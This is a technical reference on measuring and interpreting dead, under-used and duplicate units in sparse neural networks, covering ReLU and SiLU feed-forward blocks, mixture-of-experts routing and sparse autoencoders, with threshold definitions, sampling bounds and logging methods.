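# Dead Neurons and Representation Collapse in Sparse Networks: How to Measure Utilisation and Restore It

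## How sparse networks leave capacity unused

In a sparse neural network, most neurons output zero on any given input, or most of the connections between neurons are missing. Sparsity can save computation and make a network easier to interpret, but it can also make waste harder to notice. A layer may have thousands of neurons and use only a few dozen on each input, and some may never activate on any input in the dataset. Others may activate regularly but add nothing because they compute the same thing as another neuron. Both kinds still take up memory, and they leave the network with less working capacity than its parameter count suggests.

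### Neurons and feed-forward blocks

A neuron multiplies each number in an input vector $x$ by the matching weight in a learned vector $w$ and adds up the products, usually with a constant $b$ called the bias. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation, $z = x \cdot w + b$. An activation function then turns $z$ into the neuron's output, or activation.

The simplest activation function in wide use is ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into exactly zero. GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives. Both multiply $z$ by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1:

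$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At $z = -1$, ReLU gives 0, GELU about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off, while a smooth one is almost never exactly zero. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with each kind. Its layers had 5,632 neurons, and an average token (a word or piece of a word) produced a nonzero output in 911 of them with ReLU and in all 5,632 with SiLU. Counting zeros thus cannot reveal an unused neuron in a SiLU network, and formal tests for such networks need a threshold instead.

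Most of the neurons discussed here sit in Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A Transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In its plain form the block is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 .$$

Each column of $W_1$ holds one neuron's incoming weights, and each row of $W_2$ holds one neuron's outgoing weights. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) write the same block, without biases, as a sum over neurons, $\sum_i \max(0,\, x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$. Neuron $i$ has a fixed output vector $v_i$, and its activation sets how much of that vector is added to the total, so a neuron with zero activation adds nothing.

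The hidden layer of a feed-forward block is wider than its input, and the ratio of the two widths is called the expansion factor. In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) put the usual value at about 4 and note that these blocks hold roughly two thirds of a Transformer's parameters outside its embeddings. Unused neurons in these blocks can therefore waste a large share of the model's parameters.

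Recent models mostly use a gated block, which has three weight matrices:

$$h = \phi(xW_g) \odot (xW_u), \qquad y = hW_d ,$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden neuron now has two sets of incoming weights, and the gate $\phi(xW_g)$ scales the other product. If $\phi$ is ReLU, a negative gate pre-activation silences the neuron whatever the other product is. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared the two designs at equal parameter count and computation, which meant cutting the gated hidden layer from 3,072 neurons to 2,048. The gated blocks predicted missing text better, with a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 for a SiLU gate against 1.677 for the plain ReLU block. *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) describes the SiLU-gated version, SwiGLU, as the common choice in modern Transformers.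 Many current models therefore have no exact zeros to count.

### Four kinds of sparsity

Activation sparsity is the fraction of a layer's neurons that are inactive on a single input, averaged over inputs. ReLU networks become sparse during training even without a training term that encourages it. In T5-Base, a text model with 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward block, Li and colleagues found that about half of the activations were nonzero before training, as expected with random weights. After training, the average was 2.7%, with individual layers between 1.1% and 12.0%. Developers can lower the nonzero share further with an L1 penalty, an extra training term that penalises the total size of the activations. Cetin and colleagues used one to reduce their average number of active neurons from 911 to 29.

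A top-k rule enforces sparsity directly by keeping the $k$ largest values in a layer and setting the rest to zero. The number of active neurons is then known in advance, which helps in designing fast hardware routines. Asghari and colleagues also tested local winner-take-all, a variant that splits the layer into groups and keeps only the largest value in each. Neither rule determines in advance which neurons will be active, so a neuron can be set to zero on every input.

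Weight sparsity means that many of the connections between neurons are set to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with the vast majority of their weights at zero to make their workings easier to understand. At any given loss, the circuits for particular tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models. In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), an automated procedure found explanations for up to 20–30% of the influential nonzero weights, compared with 0–3% in dense models. The same weights are zero for every input, but this does not determine how many neurons fire, since a neuron with only a few incoming connections can be active on every token.

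Mixture-of-experts models are sparse at a coarser level. Their layers replace the single feed-forward block with a set of parallel blocks called experts (*Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, 2026). A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. In *Function Over Form* (2026), He, Liu and colleagues trained language models with 128 experts per layer and 8 in use per token. Each expert had a hidden layer of 768 neurons, so an expert that receives no tokens leaves all 768 unused.

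Sparse autoencoders put activation sparsity to a different purpose. Researchers record the activations of a model that they have already trained, and then train a separate, much wider layer to reconstruct them:

$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Here $x$ is the recorded activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and $f$ is either a top-k rule or a ReLU combined with a penalty on activity. The neurons of this layer are called latents. Ideally, each latent responds to one recognisable feature of the original model's processing, so a latent that never responds is useless for this purpose. Neurons, latents and experts can all go unused, and we use "unit" to mean any of the three.

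### One input and a whole dataset

A layer of four neurons and a dataset of four inputs are enough to show why sparsity differs from waste. The entries below are activations, and a neuron's firing rate is the fraction of inputs on which it is active.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 50% |
| Neuron B | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
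| Neuron C | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 25% |
| Neuron D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Every column has one active neuron out of four, so activation sparsity is 75% on each input. Each column looks normal on its own, but the row for neuron D shows that it never fires. Neuron D is dead on this dataset, and deleting it would change no output.

Utilisation is the share of a layer's capacity that is used at some point over a dataset. Here it is three neurons out of four, but it could be higher or lower with activation sparsity still at 75%. All four neurons would be in use if D activated on input 4 instead of A, and only one would be if A alone activated on every input.

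The average firing rate of the neurons equals the average fraction of neurons active per input, because both are the number of nonzero entries divided by the total number of entries in the table. In the example, both are 4/16, or 25%. Sparsity therefore fixes a layer's mean firing rate but not how much individual neurons' rates vary around it, and whether any neurons are dead depends on that variation.

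*Sparse Filtering*, a paper by Ngiam, Koh and colleagues on learning features without labels, describes a table of the same form and three properties one might want it to have. Population sparsity means that each column has few active entries. Lifetime sparsity means that each row has few active entries. High dispersal means that the rows have about the same mean squared activation. A row of zeros like D's satisfies lifetime sparsity perfectly, and only high dispersal rules it out.

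Real networks with sparse activations differ in how many of their neurons never fire. To check whether T5's sparse activations came from a small group of neurons that always fire while the rest never do, Li and colleagues ran 800 text examples, or 409,600 tokens, through the first encoder layer. About 93.5% of the neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, but none was dead. The rarest fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or around four of them. That neuron would most likely have looked dead in a sample of 10,000 tokens, so a count of dead neurons means little without the sample size. In Cetin and colleagues' penalised model, which had 29 active neurons per token, over 30% of the neurons, averaged across layers, had become permanently inactive. The two models differ in architecture and size as well as in sparsity, so comparing them cannot show what causes neurons to die. It does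 show that when very few neurons are active per token, a layer may still use all of its neurons or may lose about a third of them.

### Dead, unevenly used and duplicate units

A layer can also waste capacity with every neuron firing.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Neuron B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Neuron C | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
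| Neuron D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |

No neuron here is dead, and all four are used equally. The rows have identical mean squared activations, so the layer has high dispersal as Ngiam and colleagues define it. But B is a copy of A. Since the two always have the same activation $a$, their joint contribution to the output is $a v_A + a v_B = a(v_A + v_B)$, and one neuron with the output vector $v_A + v_B$ could replace both. The layer has four neurons but only three dimensions of variation. Identifying the copy requires the activation values, not just a record of which neurons fired, because C and D also fire on the same inputs as each other without being copies.

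The tables contain three separate failures. A dead unit has a row of zeros. Use is uneven when some units are active much more often than others, and the first table shows a mild case in A. A unit is under-used if it is active much less often than it would be if use were even. A representation has collapsed when rows repeat one another or, more generally, when activations vary along only a few directions, even if no two rows match exactly.

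Uneven use is the hardest of these to judge because some of it is healthy. A neuron that responds to a rare word should fire rarely. Ngiam and colleagues say that high dispersal is not strictly necessary for good features. He and colleagues regard some imbalance as a by-product of specialisation, since experts in different subjects receive different numbers of tokens.

Fixing one failure does not necessarily fix another. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that a change to the router spread inputs measurably more evenly over experts (p = 0.035).

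Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 67.8%, a difference well within chance, though with six random seeds the experiment could not exclude a gain of a few points. Among three runs of the unmodified model, the one with the most lopsided routing had the highest accuracy, 71.6%. According to the paper, the experts had not learned different functions, so spreading inputs among them added nothing new. This is an inference from the accuracy figures, but it matches the second table, where the experts are used evenly but their content is duplicated. The reverse also occurs. He and colleagues point out that experts can have very different weights and still receive no tokens, because those weights suit inputs that never arrive.

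Papers in the field blur the distinction by using "collapse" for both uneven use and lost diversity. In *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, "routing collapse" means that a few experts attract most tokens while many stay almost idle. *Robust Experts* (2025) uses the term in the same way and also calls the effect "dying expert". In *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022) use "collapse" for a loss of variety in the hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. They argue that training pulls each token's hidden state towards the vectors that the router uses to identify its experts. Their models had 32 experts and hidden states of 768 numbers, so the router's vectors could span at most 32 of the 768 dimensions.

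A single paper sometimes uses "collapse" in both senses. He et al. list "expert collapse" and redundancy as separate problems in their abstract, then write of "expert collapse via redundancy" in a figure caption. The survey *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026) warns that "collapse" can refer to different concepts. To avoid confusion, the term "router collapse" can be used when a router sends most tokens to a few experts, and "representation collapse" when the units lose diversity in what they compute.

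## Choosing a test for dead and under-used neurons

A dead neuron is easy to spot as a row of zeros when there are four neurons and four inputs, but real layers have thousands of neurons and the models read billions of tokens. Researchers therefore have to decide which outputs count as inactive and how many tokens a neuron must stay inactive for to count as dead. Published tests differ on both, so the same neuron can be dead under one test and alive under another.

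### Exact zero on every input

The simplest test calls a neuron dead if its output is exactly zero on every token in a sample. It suits ReLU neurons, blocks with a ReLU gate and top-k layers, which all produce exact zeros. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) applied the test to OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The sample had over 20 million tokens of encyclopaedia articles, code, legal text and other material. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. The paper notes that either nothing can activate these neurons or they respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

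Algebra can sometimes prove that a ReLU neuron will never fire. The neuron's pre-activation $x \cdot w + b$ is at most $\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert + b$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. If the model scales every input to a fixed length, a bias negative enough to make this bound zero or less proves that the neuron is dead. No such proof exists for a neuron without a bias, because reversing the sign of $x$ reverses the sign of the pre-activation, so any neuron with nonzero weights fires on half of all possible input directions. Cetin and colleagues used feed-forward layers without biases, so the dead neurons in those layers were dead only on the inputs that the rest of the model supplied.

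Definitions also differ on whether a dead neuron must stay inactive. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead only if it becomes inactive during training and remains so. Most other papers use "dead" for both. It is clearer to state the sample on which a neuron is dead, and to call it permanently dead only with separate evidence.

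An exact-zero test can also count useless neurons as alive, because a neuron passes if it fires just once in 20 million tokens. In a weight-sparse network, a neuron may even fire constantly and still contribute nothing because all its outgoing weights are zero. Inspecting the weights reveals such neurons without any data.

### Firing-rate thresholds

A firing-rate threshold catches neurons that fire too rarely to matter, which a count of neurons that never fire would miss. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 feed-forward neurons of a small language model and plotted the firing rates of the latents. In one run, the rates formed two clusters, around $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$. Almost all the latents in the more active cluster had a recognisable meaning, but almost none in the other did. Bricken and colleagues describe the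 latents in the less active cluster as de facto dead.

A cut-off between the two clusters would separate them in that run. In wide autoencoders with a strong L1 penalty, the clusters overlapped, so to tell them apart the researchers also needed to measure each latent's bias and how closely its encoder and decoder weights aligned.

No single cut-off suits every layer. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (Roy, Misra and Singh, 2026) counts a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. The features that Bricken and colleagues studied typically fired on between 0.1% and 0.0001% of tokens, so most of them would count as dead under this rule. It is better to compare each unit with the layer's mean firing rate, which every unit would match if use were even. In a top-k layer that keeps $k$ of its $m$ units, the mean rate is $k/m$. A unit that fires well below this rate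 is under-used, though that is not always a fault.

### Magnitude thresholds for smooth activations

*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) verifies that SiLU is below zero for every negative input, so tests for inactive SiLU neurons need a threshold. The obvious test counts a neuron as inactive when the absolute value of its output is below a small number $\varepsilon$.

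Activation size depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a gated block, halving a neuron's weights in $W_u$ and doubling its outgoing weights in $W_d$ halves its activation without changing the function the block computes. A fixed $\varepsilon$ could therefore classify the neuron as active in one network and inactive in an equivalent one.

Multiplying the activation by the length of the neuron's output vector removes this problem. The product, $|h_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$, is the size of what neuron $i$ adds to the block's output, and rescaling leaves it unchanged. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses the same product as the activation of an autoencoder latent to prevent a related problem, in which the autoencoder evades the L1 penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its decoder weights.

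### The dormancy score

Instead of choosing an absolute threshold, one can compare each neuron with the rest of its layer. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a score of this kind for networks that learn by trial and error from rewards. For neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons, it is

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|},$$

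where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. The neuron is $\tau$-dormant if $s_i \le \tau$.

In the first table of the previous section, neurons A to D have mean activations of 0.5, 0.3, 0.175 and 0. Dividing these by the layer's mean of about 0.244 gives scores of 2.05, 1.23, 0.72 and 0. Under Sokar and colleagues' formula, the scores in a layer average 1 and sum to the number of neurons, not to 1 as their paper states. A threshold of $\tau = 0.1$ is therefore a tenth of the layer's mean activation. Sokar and colleagues used $\tau = 0$, the exact-zero test, for their initial analysis, and 0.025 or 0.1 to select neurons for resetting.

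A ReLU neuron's mean activation is its firing rate multiplied by its average strength when it fires, so a low score can mean that it fires rarely or that it fires weakly. In T5, the average neuron fired on 2.7% of tokens. In such a layer, a neuron that fired at ordinary strength on 0.2% of tokens would score about 0.07 and count as dormant at $\tau = 0.1$, even if it usefully detected a rare word.

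Comparing neurons within a layer also has side effects. The scores stay the same if every activation in the layer shrinks a thousandfold. If one neuron in a layer of 100 becomes a thousand times as active as each of the others, the scores of the other 99 drop to 0.09 even though their activations haven't changed. A neuron with the same large output on every input scores well, although a constant could replace it.

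*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies three features of newer networks that make the score less reliable. Merging branches hides each neuron's contribution. Activation functions such as Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope below zero, let a neuron contribute when its pre-activation is negative. Normalisation rescales outputs across a layer, so their size reveals less about any one neuron. The paper's alternative, GraMa, keeps the formula but replaces activation with the size of the gradient, which training uses to update the network.

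The GraMa paper compared the scores by sorting one agent's neurons by activation and by gradient. Resets based on dormancy affected many neurons with large gradients and missed many with small ones. The two measures therefore disagree, but the comparison cannot show which is better, because it judged neurons by gradient, which is also what GraMa uses. The choice of gradient also matters, because the printed formula uses the gradient with respect to a neuron's output, which can be large even for a ReLU neuron that never fires. The gradient that disappears in a dead neuron is the one on its incoming weights.

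### How long to watch

Each of these tests needs an observation window. Cetin and colleagues used a single training step of about a million tokens. For autoencoder latents, Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens, as did Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) still uses this window, counting a latent as dead if the top-k rule selected it on none of the last 10 million activations. Bricken and colleagues waited 12,500 steps of 8,192 activations each, about 102 million in total, before resetting a latent.

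The last column below gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the firing rate of a unit that never fired in the window, assuming tokens are independent.

| Source | Window | Upper bound on firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cetin and colleagues | 1,048,576 tokens | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | 10 million tokens | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Voita and colleagues | over 20 million tokens | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
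| Bricken and colleagues | about 102 million activations | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

Some papers give the window only in training steps. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 steps for one model and 1,000 for another. Readers can compare these step counts with other windows only if they know the batch size.

A longer window catches latents that fire more rarely, but during training it also takes longer to identify dead ones. A latent that stopped firing 5 million activations ago still counts as alive under a 10-million-activation window. No latent can count as dead during the first 10 million activations, so a dead count of zero at a checkpoint in that period is uninformative.

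### What zero firings prove

If a neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the probability that it stays silent on all of $N$ independent tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

A neuron that fires on average once in a million tokens ($p = 10^{-6}$) has about a 35% chance of not firing in a window of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ tokens, and about a 0.005% chance of not firing in a window of 10 million.

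The same formula gives the bounds in the table. Setting $e^{-pN}$ to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives $p \approx 3/N$. If a neuron's true firing rate were any higher, it would have had a less than 5% chance of never firing. This bound holds for one neuron chosen in advance. For it to hold for all 5,632 neurons in a layer at once, the 3 has to rise to about 11.6.

Bricken and colleagues found latents near $p = 10^{-7}$, and whether such a latent looks dead depends heavily on the length of the window. A latent with exactly that rate would look dead 90% of the time in a one-million-token window, 37% of the time in a 10-million-token window, and almost never in the 102-million-token window. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data with known features, reports similar latents that had counted as dead but still fired occasionally, at intervals far longer than the window.

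A fixed window also becomes a less reliable test as a layer gets wider. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues had between 1 million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active per token. If all latents fired equally often, each would fire up to 2,900 times in 10 million tokens in the smallest autoencoder and at most 89 times in the largest. A latent that fires at a hundredth of that rate could fire about 29 times in the smallest autoencoder and would be hard to miss. In the largest, it would fire less than once on average, and the test would wrongly classify it as dead at least 41% of the time. Some of the apparent increase in dead latents with width may therefore come from the test.

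Real tokens are not independent. Cetin and colleagues note that nonzero activations correlate strongly within a sequence. A neuron that responds to chemistry, for example, may fire dozens of times in one article and never in the next hundred. If a neuron fires $c$ times on average in each sequence where it fires at all, the chance of missing it is roughly $e^{-pN/c}$, and the upper bound on its firing rate rises from $3/N$ to $3c/N$. With $c = 10$, a one-million-token window misses a neuron that fires once per million tokens about 90% of the time, instead of 35%.

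In the extreme case, a neuron fires on every token of some sequences and on none of the others. A training step in Cetin and colleagues' experiment, with 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, would then provide only 512 independent observations, and the bound would be $3/512$, or 0.6%. Nobody can measure $c$ for a neuron that has never fired, but it can be estimated from rarely active neurons in the same layer. Taking fewer tokens from each of many more documents reduces the problem. Bricken and colleagues sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts and shuffled them.

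Such sampling must still cover every position in a sequence. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only at the first few positions, whatever the text. Even a very large sample would make these neurons look dead if it left out those positions.

### Testing for permanence

Cetin and colleagues call over 30% of their neurons "permanently inactive", but a window of one training step cannot show that.

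Rare firing is probably a smaller problem than the changing weights. With 29 of 5,632 neurons active on an average token, a typical neuron would fire about 5,400 times per step, so a silent one is at least very unusual. But because the weights keep changing, a dead share that stays at 30% may not consist of the same neurons throughout. Some may revive as others die. The researchers recorded when each neuron last fired, so they already had the data for a longer window.

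To test permanence during training, one can save the list of neurons that are dead at a given step and track what fraction of them fire at any later step. For a finished model, one can instead run a larger, fresh sample through the fixed weights. Sokar and colleagues similarly measured the overlap between current and past sets of dormant neurons, and found that it rose during training. Their measure can mislead because it divides the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller set. If 100 neurons were dormant and 90 have since revived, the remaining 10 give an overlap of 1. Dividing by the size of the earlier set gives 10%, the fraction that are still dormant.

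They also removed every neuron they found dormant during training, and the agents performed as well as before. This is good evidence that the network did not need those neurons later, though not that they would never have fired again.

### How much the threshold changes the count

Roy and colleagues tested how much the choice of threshold matters. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents to an image model and lowered the number active per image from 500 to 50 during training. The experiment was small, with three random seeds and two synthetic datasets, dSprites (simple greyscale shapes) and Shapes3D (coloured scenes). If all latents were used equally, each would be active on 50/8,192, or 0.61%, of images by the end of training.

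| Latent counts as dead below | As a multiple of the even rate | Dead, dSprites | Dead, Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.08 | 33.7% | 59.0% |
| 0.1% (default) | 0.16 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.2% | 0.33 | 35.2% | 62.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.82 | 38.7% | 64.8% |
| 1% | 1.64 | 47.6% | 68.8% |

Raising the threshold from 0.05% to 0.2% increases the share of latents counted as dead by only 1.5 percentage points on dSprites and 3 on Shapes3D. Few latents have firing rates in that range, so the choice of cut-off hardly matters there. The 1% threshold is above the even rate, so a latent firing at exactly the even rate would count as dead. The study did not test thresholds below 0.05%, including exact zero. At 0.05%, a latent could fire on 39 of the 80,000 Shapes3D validation images and still count as dead.

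The text and the tables disagree in several places. The text says that most neurons show zero or negligible activation at any threshold, which is true of Shapes3D but not of dSprites, where the share never reaches half. The dead share on Shapes3D is 62.7% in the main results but 59.8% in the threshold table at the same cut-off. The lower figure matches the result after 100 further epochs (passes through the training data), so the threshold tests probably used the models from that stage.

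The counts of specialised latents, whose activity strongly tracks one property of the image, are less trustworthy. For dSprites, one table gives 1,188 such latents with 50 active per image, but another gives 328 with 50 active and 1,188 with 500. The counts also depend heavily on the threshold for specialisation. The dSprites count falls from 2,536 at the most lenient threshold to 4 at the strictest. At lenient thresholds, dSprites has more specialised latents than Shapes3D, but at strict ones it has fewer. The dead counts are much more stable, and the 2.9-point discrepancy does not change their overall pattern.

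### Recommended definitions

In the definitions below, a neuron's contribution is its absolute activation multiplied by the length of its output vector.

| Unit | Dead on the sample | Under-used or dormant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron, or neuron with a ReLU gate | Output is exactly zero on every token | Firing rate is below a tenth of the layer's mean |
| GELU or SiLU neuron, gated or not | Largest contribution on any token is below 1% of the layer's mean contribution | Mean contribution is below a tenth of the layer's mean |
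| Autoencoder latent | Output is exactly zero on at least 10 million tokens | Firing rate is below a tenth of the layer's mean |
| Expert | The router sends it no tokens | Expert load is below a tenth of an even share |

For smooth neurons, the test uses the largest contribution because an average would count a neuron as dead even if it responds strongly to rare inputs. In weight-sparse networks, a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero also counts as dead. For latents, the count should come with a histogram of firing rates, which can reveal a cluster of latents that fire too rarely to be useful. The 1% and one-tenth cut-offs are conventions, so the counts at half and double each value are also worth reporting.

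The sample should be large enough to catch a unit that fires at a hundredth of the mean rate. For 95% confidence, this takes about $300c$ tokens divided by the mean firing rate, where the factor $c$ allows for bursts. Without that factor, Cetin and colleagues' sparse model would need about 58,000 tokens, and Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder would need at least 34 million.

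## Recording neuron firing across layers and datasets

The tests for dead and under-used neurons all require a record of how often each neuron fired, on how many tokens, and when it last fired. Ordinary training logs contain none of this, but most deep-learning frameworks let researchers attach a hook to a layer. A hook is a small function that runs whenever the layer produces an output, and a few lines of code in it can collect the counts.

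### The logging procedure

```
for each dataset d:
    for each batch in the sample of d:
        run the model on the batch
        tokens[d] += number of real tokens in the batch
        for each hidden layer l:                  # inside the hook
            on = (activations of l are nonzero)   # tokens × neurons
            count[d, l] += column sums of on
            last[d, l]   = step, for neurons that fired

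rate[d, l]  = count[d, l] / tokens[d]
dead[d, l]  = (count[d, l] is zero)
dead_all[l] = (dead[d, l] holds for every d)
```

The counters stay separate for each layer and dataset because a combined total cannot be split later. A GELU or SiLU network also needs the running sum and maximum of each neuron's contribution, because the tests for its neurons depend on the size of that contribution.

`step` is the training step number during training and the batch number for a finished model. Recording the last active step helps identify neurons that a total firing count would miss, such as one that fired a million times early in training and then stopped. Subtracting it from the current step gives the number of steps since the neuron last fired, so the same log works for observation windows of any length.

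The same log can show whether dead units stay dead. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a recovery rate for autoencoder latents, which is the fraction of latents dead in one 10,000-step window (10 to 50 million tokens) that fire in the next.

Recording neuron firing takes little storage. The 1.5-billion-parameter model of Cetin and colleagues has 28 layers of 5,632 neurons, or 157,696 in total, and storing two eight-byte numbers for each neuron takes 2.5 megabytes per dataset. Running the model takes most of the resources. Voita and colleagues ran a 66-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor by loading one layer at a time.

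In a gated block, the hook should read the product $h$ that enters $W_d$, since the gate alone does not determine what a neuron contributes. The counts should leave out padding, the filler tokens that bring short sequences up to a common length. The marker at the start of each text needs separate treatment, because Voita and colleagues found that it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons. In sequences of 2,048 tokens, a neuron that fires only on this marker has a firing rate of about 0.05%, so it can be mistaken for one that detects a rare feature of the text.

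### Live fraction, histogram and effective number

The simplest summary of a layer is its live fraction, the share of neurons that fired at least once. A neuron that fired once counts the same as one that fired on half the tokens, so the live fraction needs a histogram of firing rates beside it.

The histogram should have a logarithmic axis. In the first encoder layer of T5, Li and colleagues found neurons that fired on anywhere from about 0.001% to about 50% of tokens. If ten equal bars covered the range from 0 to 100%, the first would hold 93.5% of the neurons. Since 99% of the neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens, a logarithmic axis would separate the roughly 92.5% with rates between 1% and 10% from the 30 or so neurons with lower rates.

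A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so dead neurons need a separate bar. The bars for the lowest nonzero rates are unreliable. The smallest nonzero rate in a sample of $N$ tokens is $1/N$, which means the neuron fired once, and it could easily have fired three times or not at all in another sample of the same size.

The effective number condenses the histogram into one figure. If neuron $i$ fired $c_i$ times, its share of all firings in the layer is $p_i$, and

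$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the shares, and dead neurons add nothing to it. The effective number is the number of equally used neurons that would have the same entropy. In the first table of this reference, neurons A to D fired 2, 1, 1 and 0 times. Their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which gives $H = 1.04$ and an effective number of 2.83. This is slightly below the layer's three live neurons because they fire unevenly. The effective number ranges from 1, when only one neuron fires, to the number of live neurons, when they all fire equally often.

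The measure is common in work on codebooks, where it is called perplexity. A codebook is a learned list of vectors from which a model picks the best match for each input, and entries it never picks correspond to dead neurons. *Protein Structure Tokenization via Geometric Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) uses the formula above and also divides the result by the size of the codebook, to make codebooks of different sizes comparable. *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (2026) reports live entries and effective numbers for codebooks with 4,096 entries. It also reports the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when use is equal and approaches 1 when a few entries dominate.

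| Codebook | Live entries | Effective number | Effective number ÷ live entries | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQP-VAE | 4,096 | 3,872 | 95% | 0.184 |
| RQ-VAE, first level | 512 | 481 | 94% | 0.899 |
| DRQ-VAE+CL, third level | 2,389 | 699 | 29% | 0.865 |

The RQ-VAE codebook lost seven eighths of its entries but used the rest almost evenly. DRQ-VAE+CL kept more than half of its entries alive but used them very unevenly. Their Gini coefficients are nearly the same, so the Gini coefficient alone does not distinguish dead entries from uneven use, but the live count and the effective number together do.

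Unlike codebook entries, many neurons fire on the same token. A neuron that fires on every token produces a large share of the firings even though its firing gives no information about the input, and a few such neurons can lower the effective number. The measure also doesn't account for what the neurons compute. In the earlier table with a duplicate neuron, the effective number is 4, although three neurons could do the same work.

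### Why a network average hides failing layers

All of these figures should be recorded separately for each layer. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 ReLU neurons per layer. They counted how many neurons were active on an average token and how many fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Across the network, 69.7% of the neurons fired at least once. The last column below shows the mean firing rate of the live neurons, which is the second column divided by the third.

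| Layer | Active on an average token | Live over the batch | Mean firing rate of live neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3.1% |

Layer 0 differs most from the average. About 4,400 of its neurons fire at least once in the batch, and the other 28,400 never do. Activation sparsity doesn't reveal this, because layer 0 has more active neurons per token than layers 4 and 5, where most neurons fire at some point in the batch. Across the six layers, the correlation between the percentage of neurons active per token and the percentage that fire at least once in the batch is close to zero.

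Firing rates within a sequence show the same pattern. Among neurons that fired at least once in a 512-token sequence, the median neuron fired on 13.5% of tokens in layer 0 and 0.5% in layer 4. The most active tenth of these neurons in layer 0 fired on at least 94.6% of tokens.

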